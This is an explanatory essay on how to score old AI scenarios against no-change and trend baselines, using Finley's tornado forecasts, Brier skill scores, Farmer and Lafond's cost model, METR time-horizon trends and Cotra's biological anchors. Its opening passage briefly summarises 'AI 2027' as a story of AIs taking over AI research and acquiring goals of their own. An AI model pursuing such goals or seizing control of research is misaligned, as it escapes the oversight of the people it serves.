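# Comparing old AI scenarios with naive baselines to separate skill from luck

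## What an AI scenario is and why its hit rate needs a baseline

An AI scenario is a story of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years. It usually gives dates for its events but not probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote the two best-documented examples. "What 2026 looks like", which he published in August 2021 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes 2022 to 2026 year by year. "AI 2027", which he and colleagues at a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. Most of the dates in the first story have now passed and those in the second are arriving, so people have begun to grade them, and the early grades have earned Kokotajlo a reputation for foresight. How much he deserves it depends on how well a much simpler forecast would have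 done on the same statements.

### Stories, odds and planning exercises

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, trace the modern use of "scenario", originally a theatre term, to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, who used it for his hypothetical stories about war. They compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found a good deal of agreement, although scholars of the field have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what the word means. In their synthesis, a scenario is a narrative about the future and about forces outside the planner's organisation. It should be possible and plausible, and it belongs to a set of scenarios that are meaningful alternatives to one another.

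A company that plans with scenarios, as Shell did, writes several and tests its strategy against each, and no single one has to come true. AI scenarios mostly follow a single story. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has only one, and "AI 2027" has one until a late fork leads to two endings.

Probability forecasters, unlike scenario planners, break the future into discrete events and assign each a probability, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to do more than judge how plausible each one is, while forecasters think they can calculate the odds.

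An AI scenario has the dates and detail of a forecast but, like a planning narrative, gives no odds. Kokotajlo's method was to write a history of 2022, assume it had happened, write 2023 on top of it, and so on. A story built this way will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, which is a good reason to grade its claims one at a time. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%, even though the author can expect eight of them to be right.

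Choosing the most likely event at every step creates a subtler problem, which Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", explained on the podcast AXRP in episode 50 (2026). If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely continuation will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. The team therefore tried to keep its story from being too normal. It also had to settle details that nobody could foresee. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so a scenario like this contains some claims that its own authors expected to be wrong.

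### Whether anyone should grade a scenario

Many people who work with scenarios would object to scoring them by hit rate. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, states in its 2014 glossary (reproduced by the Openmod Initiative) that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise governments to use even forecasts of advanced AI to help structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on their odds. On this view, a low hit rate does not make a scenario a failure. Kokotajlo himself warns in the 2021 essay that the world will probably diverge from his scenario quickly, and in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) he calls it a best guess at a plausible continuation of each year, without confidence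 in every detail.

The objection works well for a set of planning scenarios but less well for these two, because their authors and readers treat them as a track record. The team page of "AI 2027", AI Futures Project's *About Us*, lists the 2021 essay among Kokotajlo's credentials as a scenario forecast that "held up well". Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", opened Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with the same essay and the verdict "He got it all right", then listed several things it got wrong. Asterisk's interviewer called the predictions frighteningly accurate. It is understandable that people use such evidence because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration. But if a scenario's successes count in favour of its author's judgement, its failures must count against it, and we must also consider how easy the successes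 were to predict.

Kokotajlo also challenged critics in 2021, saying that anyone who later held his errors against him should produce their own trajectory written that year, equally detailed and more accurate. This is a very strict standard for comparison, since hardly anyone wrote one. A critic can instead compare the scenario with a simple rule that answers the same questions. For example, in the essay's account of 2026, AI products have not yet sped up world economic growth. Anyone who assumed that growth would continue as before would have made the same prediction.

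Such a rule is a baseline, a simple forecast that needs no special insight. A grader scores it on the same claims as the scenario.

### How grading works

The grader first extracts claims, meaning statements that somebody could check. This takes judgment, because graders can read the same passage differently. In the 2025 chapter of Kokotajlo's essay, AIs can now play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. One grader may read this as a claim that AIs will reach that level by the end of 2025. Another may read it as a claim that they will first reach it in 2025, and a third may add the technical route that the essay describes.

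The grader should next decide what would count as true, and the Diplomacy case shows why this should happen before looking at the outcome. An AI called Cicero played the game well in 2022, which makes the first version of the claim true and the second off by three years. Even the first version is in some doubt, because Kokotajlo himself said in the interview with Asterisk that Cicero matched human players only as long as they did not know they were facing an AI. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton saw the general problem in 1889. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) recounts that Clayton accepted that judges of weather forecasts need some latitude, but wanted them to state in advance how much, to keep out personal bias.

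Then the grader judges each claim against the evidence, and some claims will be hard to judge. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that his predictions about chip factories were not quantified enough for anyone to say exactly how wrong they were. How the grader scores unclear claims can affect the hit rate more than any single clear claim does. Suppose a hypothetical scenario makes 40 claims, of which 24 are true, 8 are false and 8 are unclear. Its hit rate is 75% if the grader drops the unclear claims, 70% if each earns half a point and 60% if they all count as failures.

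The last step is to summarize the grades, usually as a hit rate, the share of graded claims that came true. (In weather forecasting, the term often means the share of actual events that were forecast.) A simple hit rate gives every claim equal weight, so a grader who splits one prediction into three triples its weight. Weighting claims by difficulty is one remedy. The hit rate also doesn't penalize a scenario for leaving out an important development, because there is no claim about it to grade.

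### Finley's tornadoes

The classic demonstration that a high hit rate can mean very little dates from 1884. Between March and May, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains, generally twice a day. His grading, which Murphy describes in detail, followed all the steps above. The forecasts stated only whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and Finley treated them as "tornado" and "no tornado". He counted a tornado forecast as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during the forecast period. He had reports from more than 800 stations, which he admitted were too few to cover the area.

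The pooled results were these:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado", without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a correspondent of the journal *Science* who made the same complaint, attributing the higher score to "an ignoramus in tornado studies".

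Nearly all of Finley's success came from the 2,680 quiet occasions. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, only 28 came true. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, another early critic, thought the real mistake was averaging such different kinds of prediction together. The same criticism applies to scenarios, which also mix bold claims with safe ones. A writer can raise a hit rate by adding statements that some old problem will remain unsolved, or that a large economy will look much as it did the year before. These statements may be sensible to include, but getting them right doesn't show unusual foresight.

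### The Brier score and the skill score

To compare a forecast with a baseline, a grader needs a measure of error. For probability forecasts the usual one goes back to a US Weather Bureau statistician, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

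Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. (Brier's own version summed over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.) Squaring the errors penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.30 by reporting that the event is certain.

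The skill score sets the error of the forecast against that of the baseline:

$$SS = 1 - \frac{\text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's Brier score, in the halved form now common, was 0.095. Forecasting a 20% chance of rain every time, which Brier offered as a possible climatological average, would have scored 0.22. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.095/0.22, or about 0.57, which means the forecaster's error was about 57% lower than the baseline's.

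Finley gave no probabilities, but "tornado" and "no tornado" can stand for probabilities of 1 and 0. Each wrong forecast then adds one penalty point and each right one adds none, so comparing the forecasts only requires counting errors. Finley made 72 + 23 = 95 errors, while the permanent forecast of "no tornado" made 51.

$$SS = 1 - \frac{95}{51} \approx -0.86$$

By this standard Finley was much worse than useless. He does far better against a baseline that also calls 100 tornadoes but places them at random. Ebert and Milne calculate that his 28 correct calls are about 15 times what such a guesser could expect. The guesser would make about 147 errors, which gives Finley a skill score of 1 − 95/147, or roughly 0.36. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports the same figure. Finley knew something about where tornadoes would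 strike, but he issued so many false alarms that he would have made fewer errors by never forecasting one.

A bare count may not be the right measure, because it treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a tornado that arrives without warning, and most people in a tornado's path would consider the missed warning worse. Ebert and Milne prefer a measure that Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1884, the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the share of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm. By this measure, Finley scores 0.52 and always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero. But the calculation needs a full count of the occasions on which nothing happened, which a grader working from the text of a scenario rarely has.

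### Scoring claims that carry no probabilities

The simplest way to score a scenario is to treat every claim as a plain yes or no, as Finley did. If the scenario has 10 wrong claims out of 40 and the baseline has 16, the skill score is 1 − 10/16, or about 0.38. Anyone can repeat the calculation without guessing how confident the author was. But this method discards all information about confidence. A detail that Lifland and his colleagues thought 15% likely counts as if they had been certain of it, which worsens its expected Brier score from about 0.13 to 0.85. The method therefore makes authors look less accurate than their beliefs were when they fill in details to complete a story, and it favors authors who keep to vague or safe remarks.

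For quantities, such as revenue or the cost of training a model, a grader can measure how far off a forecast was. In an example of ten daily temperature forecasts from CAWCR's forecast verification guide, the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss regardless of direction, is 2.8 degrees. The guide's figures can also be used to compare the forecaster with a rule that predicts each day will be as warm as the day before. Over the nine days for which the rule has a previous day to copy, the forecaster's misses add up to 22 degrees and the rule's to 41, which gives the forecaster a skill score of 0.46. This method gives credit for near misses, which a yes-or-no judgement would not, but it can't grade claims without numbers, and those make up most of the text in most scenarios. Absolute errors can also mislead when quantities grow very fast. If the true value is 100, a forecast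 of 200 misses by 100 and a forecast of 50 misses by only 50, although both are off by a factor of two. A grader who cares about proportions should compare logarithms instead.

A grader can also ask the author what probabilities the story implied. In principle this is the best option, because it supplies the numbers the narrative left out and allows a proper Brier score, but answers given long after publication are less reliable. "AI 2027" was published with numerical forecasts in a side panel and in supplements, so those are safe to use. When Lifland gave AXRP the figure for the AIs' goals, little more than a year after publication, he said he had forgotten the exact number. An author who already knows the outcome may also remember being more confident in the successful predictions than they were. Inferring probabilities from the story's wording isn't safe either. In Asterisk's *How Not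 To Predict The Future*, 23 NATO analysts had to turn phrases of this kind into numbers, and "probable" could mean 30% to one analyst and 80% to another.

### Baselines, skill and luck

Three kinds of baseline are useful for AI scenarios. The no-change baseline is the forecast that every quantity stays at its present value and no new event occurs. The trend baseline extends a past trend by a rule the grader fixes in advance. The contemporary baseline is the set of predictions made in surveys, forecasting tournaments or informed commentary when the author wrote the scenario.

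Skill here means the ability to forecast with less error than such a baseline, and to do so again on new questions. Luck is the part of a good result that the same person, using the same method on new questions, would not repeat. A positive skill score is evidence of skill, but it can also come from luck, and CAWCR warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he got the sequence of developments in his 2021 essay by asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology, but that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. If he is right, a grader should score the order of events separately from their dates, because only the score for order would help much in predicting how accurate his next scenario will be.

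## No change and trend extrapolation as baselines

A grader can build the no-change and trend baselines from past records, without knowing what anyone was forecasting at the time. Experts in several fields have struggled to beat these baselines, even though neither looks like a serious rival.

### Persistence and the random walk

Meteorologists call the no-change rule persistence. How well it works depends on how long conditions last. Suppose temperatures vary around a seasonal average with variance $\sigma^2$, and that today's departure from the average has a correlation $\rho$ with the departure on the day to be forecast. The mean squared errors of two simple rules are then

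$$\text{persistence: } 2\sigma^2(1-\rho) \qquad \text{seasonal average: } \sigma^2$$

Persistence is more accurate than forecasting the average only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8, persistence has an error of 0.4$\sigma^2$, less than half the error of forecasting the average. When the forecast is so far ahead that today's weather no longer matters, $\rho$ is close to zero and persistence has about twice the error of the average. To show skill, a forecaster should beat whichever rule is more accurate at that range.

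Exchange rates have no obvious average to return to over a few months. A common model for them is the random walk, in which each new value equals the last one plus an unpredictable step. The best forecast for any later date is therefore today's rate, and the typical error grows with the square root of the time ahead. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested this rule against the leading exchange-rate models of the 1970s, which relied on differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and trade balances. They fitted the models to the dollar's rates against the mark, yen and pound, and to a weighted average of its rates, then forecast up to twelve months ahead. The random walk did about as well as any of the models, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the true later values of the explanatory variables, which no real forecaster would have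 known.

The models' causal assumptions were reasonable and the models fitted past data, but this did not make them useful for forecasting. An AI scenario can likewise give a persuasive account of causes and still be no more accurate than a rule that ignores them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a much broader test. Over nearly two decades he collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers: a variable such as economic growth or political freedom would stay about where it was, go up or go down. "About where it was" meant within a band around the present value, whose width depended on how much the variable had moved in the past.

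Tetlock scored several mechanical rules on the same questions. One rule, which he compared to a dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave each answer a probability of one third. Base-rate rules gave each answer the frequency with which it had occurred before. Extrapolation rules predicted that a country's recent trend would continue, some cautiously and others with great confidence. He also used formal time-series models, which are statistical equations that predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables.

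The experts' probabilities were further from the actual frequencies than the chimpanzee's, although the experts were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. Tetlock found no domain in which the experts clearly beat even the crude extrapolation rules. On his measure, the best human forecasters predicted at most about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for simple extrapolation and 47% for the time-series models.

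Tetlock wrote the questions himself and applied them to many countries, so his sample included plenty of cases in which little changed. Graders of AI scenarios usually take their questions from the scenario, so their sample is very different.

### Why "no change" is easy to beat on a scenario

People write scenarios to describe what will be different, so most of the claims that graders extract are claims of change. The no-change baseline is wrong whenever one of these claims comes true. On a claim that something will *not* happen, the baseline gives the same answer as the scenario, so the two tie.

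Suppose a scenario makes $n$ claims of change and a share $h$ of them come true. The scenario then makes $n(1-h)$ errors on these claims and the baseline makes $nh$. If $w$ is the number of errors that they share on claims of no change, the skill score is

$$SS = 1 - \frac{n(1-h) + w}{nh + w}$$

When $w$ is zero, this reduces to $2 - 1/h$. A scenario with 60% of its claims of change correct gets a skill score of 0.33, one with 75% correct gets 0.67, and any scenario with more than half correct beats the baseline. The score is then just the hit rate on a different scale. It doesn't measure how hard the claims were, because the baseline treats a new version of an existing chatbot and a scientific revolution as equally unlikely.

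Scoring against a no-change baseline removes the reward for padding a scenario with safe claims. A hypothetical scenario might make 30 claims of change, 20 of them true, and 10 true claims that something will not happen. Its hit rate is 75%. It gets 10 claims wrong and the baseline gets 20 wrong, so its skill score is 1 − 10/20, or 0.5. If the author adds 20 safe claims that nothing will happen, the hit rate rises to 83% but the skill score stays at 0.5.

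Always forecasting "no tornado" was a hard baseline for Finley to beat because most of the occasions in his record had no tornado. For a comparable test of an AI scenario, a grader would have to list developments that might have occurred in the period, including many the scenario never mentions, and count each omission as a forecast of no change. This is somewhat unfair to the author, who may not have thought about those developments. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers write the questions. One of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has tested its forecasters against both no change and trend extrapolation.

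For a quantity, the grader must also decide what stays the same. If the world economy has been growing by 3% a year, "no change" could mean that it stays the same size next year or that it grows by another 3%. Strictly, only the first is a no-change baseline for the economy's size, and almost nobody would have believed it. Holding the growth rate constant is a trend baseline, which is the more sensible comparison for anything that has been growing steadily.

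### Choosing the metric, window and curve

A trend baseline may use only data up to the scenario's information date, the last day whose facts the author could have used. Within that limit, the grader has to choose what to measure, how far back to look, what shape of curve to fit and how wide to make the error band.

Trend extrapolation has a good precedent in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes it as probably the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and its main example is from the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. In 1995 Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and predicted that a program would overtake the human champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year.

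Chess was an unusually favourable case because players and programs had ratings on the same scale, the scale had not changed for decades, and the event to be forecast was a point on it. Most claims in AI scenarios have no such measure. In 2021, for instance, there was no long record of AI performance at Diplomacy for a grader to extrapolate. A grader can try to link an event to a measured quantity, perhaps by assuming that a task will be automated once a model reaches a certain benchmark score, but this link is itself a forecast and may require as much judgement as the scenario did.

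A metric can also stop tracking progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Extending a curve past 100% is meaningless, and a curve that flattens near 100% may reflect the limits of the test rather than slower progress in the technology.

The shape of the curve matters most over long periods. A linear trend adds the same amount each year, while an exponential trend multiplies by the same factor each year and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Growth must eventually reach a ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about where it is.

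### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, into a forecasting rule with a known error. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) they model the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. With a drift of zero this is the ordinary random walk, and the best forecast is no change. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead from the last $m$ yearly changes, the rule is

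$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

Only the first and last points in the window affect the estimated drift. The forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a line fitted through all the points, because costs in this model have no tendency to return to the old line after a shock.

If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

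$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift, and it becomes the larger term at long range. For a forecast five years ahead, a window of five yearly changes gives a typical error of about 4.5 times the yearly noise, and a window of 16 gives about 2.7 times. If the noise is 0.3 on the natural-log scale, the actual cost could easily differ from the forecast by a factor of 3.8 with the short window and 2.3 with the long one.

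Farmer and Lafond tested the rule by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from each past year using only the data available by then and comparing them with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the error bands fitted well. Forecasts also improved with longer windows of past data, up to 16 years, the longest they could test properly.

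The result slightly favors trend extrapolation because they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, for showing no statistically significant improvement. For coal, whose inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, predicting no change would have been the right rule. They also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends. This suggests that extrapolations of AI progress will be less reliable, since growth rates in AI are far higher than for most of the technologies in their sample.

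Another way to extrapolate a trend is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasting cost this way also requires a forecast of production. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found Wright's law the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. They also used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The 2030 range is consistent with either very cheap solar power or no progress after 2020.

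The follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that using both laws rarely gives a grader a second, independent forecast. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Simple models against experts on energy costs

The most direct comparison between trend extrapolation and expert forecasts comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of cost forecasts for six technologies with the costs observed in 2019. One set came from experts in earlier studies, and the other came from applying four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law to past data.

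The models did better than the experts overall. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from an Italian climate research centre that includes comments by the team, the models' median forecasts were closer to the observed costs for five of the six technologies. Their 5th to 95th percentile ranges were also much more likely to contain the observed cost. The experts had been overconfident. But both sets of forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies.

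Meng's team warns against generalising from six related technologies over at most ten years. These technologies shared many policies and markets, so one burst of investment could have made all the forecasts too pessimistic. Still, the result shows that a trend baseline can be harder to beat than expert opinion, and that someone who expected faster progress than the trend could have been right.

Experts may still help when a technology's history is too short to show a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex and customised a design is, which they can judge fairly well. The method then applies the rates at which similar technologies became cheaper. A grader could do something similar for a new AI capability by using the pace of progress in older ones, but would need to justify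 the choice of comparison.

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites findings that quantitative technology forecasts have generally done better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. AI scenarios are mostly qualitative, and many look several years ahead.

### The computing trend that slowed down

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which described what became the best-known trend in the field. They found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI later added older systems to the analysis and found that before 2012 it had doubled only about every two years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, has since estimated four- to fivefold growth a year between 2010 and 2024.

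Over five years, the fast trend implies growth of about 200,000-fold, the old two-year doubling implies less than sixfold, and growth of four- to fivefold a year implies between 1,000-fold and 3,000-fold. A forecaster in 2018 who extrapolated from either the recent window or the older one would not have come close to the rate that Epoch later measured.

The fast trend also ended on an unusually large training run, for DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The trend implied that training computation would grow more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and OpenAI's description of the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Anyone who used Farmer and Lafond's rule, which starts from the latest value, would have built this outlier into every later forecast.

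A simple cost calculation could have raised doubts at the time. If the computation that a dollar buys increases by about a third each year, staying on the fast trend would raise the cost of a training run from $10 million to around $500 billion in five years. A grader may reasonably include a spending limit in a trend baseline, but only as a rule fixed in advance. If the grader adds it after seeing that growth slowed, the baseline relies on knowledge that the scenario's author did not have.

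### The METR trend that sped up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes what is now the most widely used trend of this kind. The trend tracks the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR gives an AI agent many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the AI can run, since agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

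METR fits an exponential because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity as it nears a fixed date. It does not fit an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

The doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The revision changed some of these numbers, as the doubling time from 2024 had been 109 days on the old tasks. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had estimated it in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. A grader should use whichever version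 was public at the scenario's information date.

We can see how much this matters by extending the trend from one model. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. With a doubling time of $D$ days, the forecast $t$ days later is

$$H(t) = 5.33 \times 2^{t/D} \text{ hours}$$

Over 365 days, the trend since 2019 gives 1.86 doublings and the trend since 2024 gives 4.12.

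| Fitting window | Doubling time (days) | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 93 hours | 1,612 hours |

After one year, the forecasts from the longest and shortest windows differ almost fivefold. After two years they differ 23-fold, ranging from less than two working weeks to 40 working weeks. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The choice of curve matters as well. A straight line from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would reach only about seven hours by November 2026.

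If a scenario written in early 2026 had forecast a horizon of 50 hours for November and the true value was 100, the scenario would have missed by one doubling on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 trend would have missed by about 2.4 doublings and the 2024 trend by about 0.1. The scenario's skill score would be 0.58 against the 2019 trend and roughly −8 against the 2024 trend. Whether the author looked skilled would therefore depend on which window the grader chose for the trend.

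Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster who now works at METR, faced the same choice that January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, and set her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released only two and a half months after its predecessor. By early March, Cotra thought the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

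Time horizons had become difficult to measure. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR came to consider any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis as the best models solved most of the tasks. According to METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake in March reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

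METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A grader can therefore put more weight on a claim about how fast horizons grow than on a claim that they will pass a particular number of hours. However, METR may have used stronger human experts on harder tasks, an untested bias that could still affect the doubling time.

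Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed much of that easy range in 2024 and early 2025, which may partly explain why the trend since 2024 is so steep.

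On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

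As of late 2026, the exponential trend has continued for work that a computer can check, but whether it applies to other work is less clear. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it applies poorly to real research. He compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. We should expect part of this gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work is not. But the gap is a good reason not to use METR's trend as a baseline for claims about what AI does inside companies.

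Other evidence suggests that even the recent trend was too slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company in unusual detail. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

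Growth in AI computing slowed after forecasters noticed its fast trend, while task length kept accelerating, so neither case supports a general rule that recent trends predict better or worse than long ones. It is therefore reasonable to publish projections from several windows together. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, projects growth at the average rate since 2010, then repeats the calculation with windows of 10 and 30 years. A grader of an AI scenario could report a skill score against the trend from each window, and claim that the scenario beat the trend only if it beat all of them.

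### One wrong rate in the biological anchors model

Cotra's earlier and more famous underestimate shows how a forecast that combines several trends can go wrong. In 2020, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she wrote a long draft report estimating when AI would be able to transform the economy. It became known as "biological anchors" because it estimated the computation needed to train such an AI from biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs over a childhood and the computation evolution might have needed to produce a human brain. Her median date was around 2050.

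The model then asked when somebody could afford that much computation. Its basic structure was

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. In the model, transformative AI becomes affordable when effective compute reaches the biological estimate. All three terms were forecasts that started from past data, so a reader could check each one separately a few years later.

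Scott Alexander did this in a retrospective on Cotra's model. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. She assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and later research found about 200%, a tripling each year. Over five years, 30% compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% to a 243-fold one.

Because the three terms multiply, one wrong growth rate can shift the final date by many years even if the others are right. Suppose, for simplicity, that effective compute must grow a billionfold and that spending and hardware together double it every year. This takes about 22 years if algorithmic progress is 30% a year, but less than 12 if it is 200%.

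The data available in 2020 would not have led a careful forecaster to 200%. Alexander points out that there was only one real study of algorithmic progress, by Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. It found that the computation needed to match an older image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra rounded the rate down. If she had extended it unchanged, she would have expected a 13-fold improvement over five years, which is better than 3.7-fold but still far from 243-fold.

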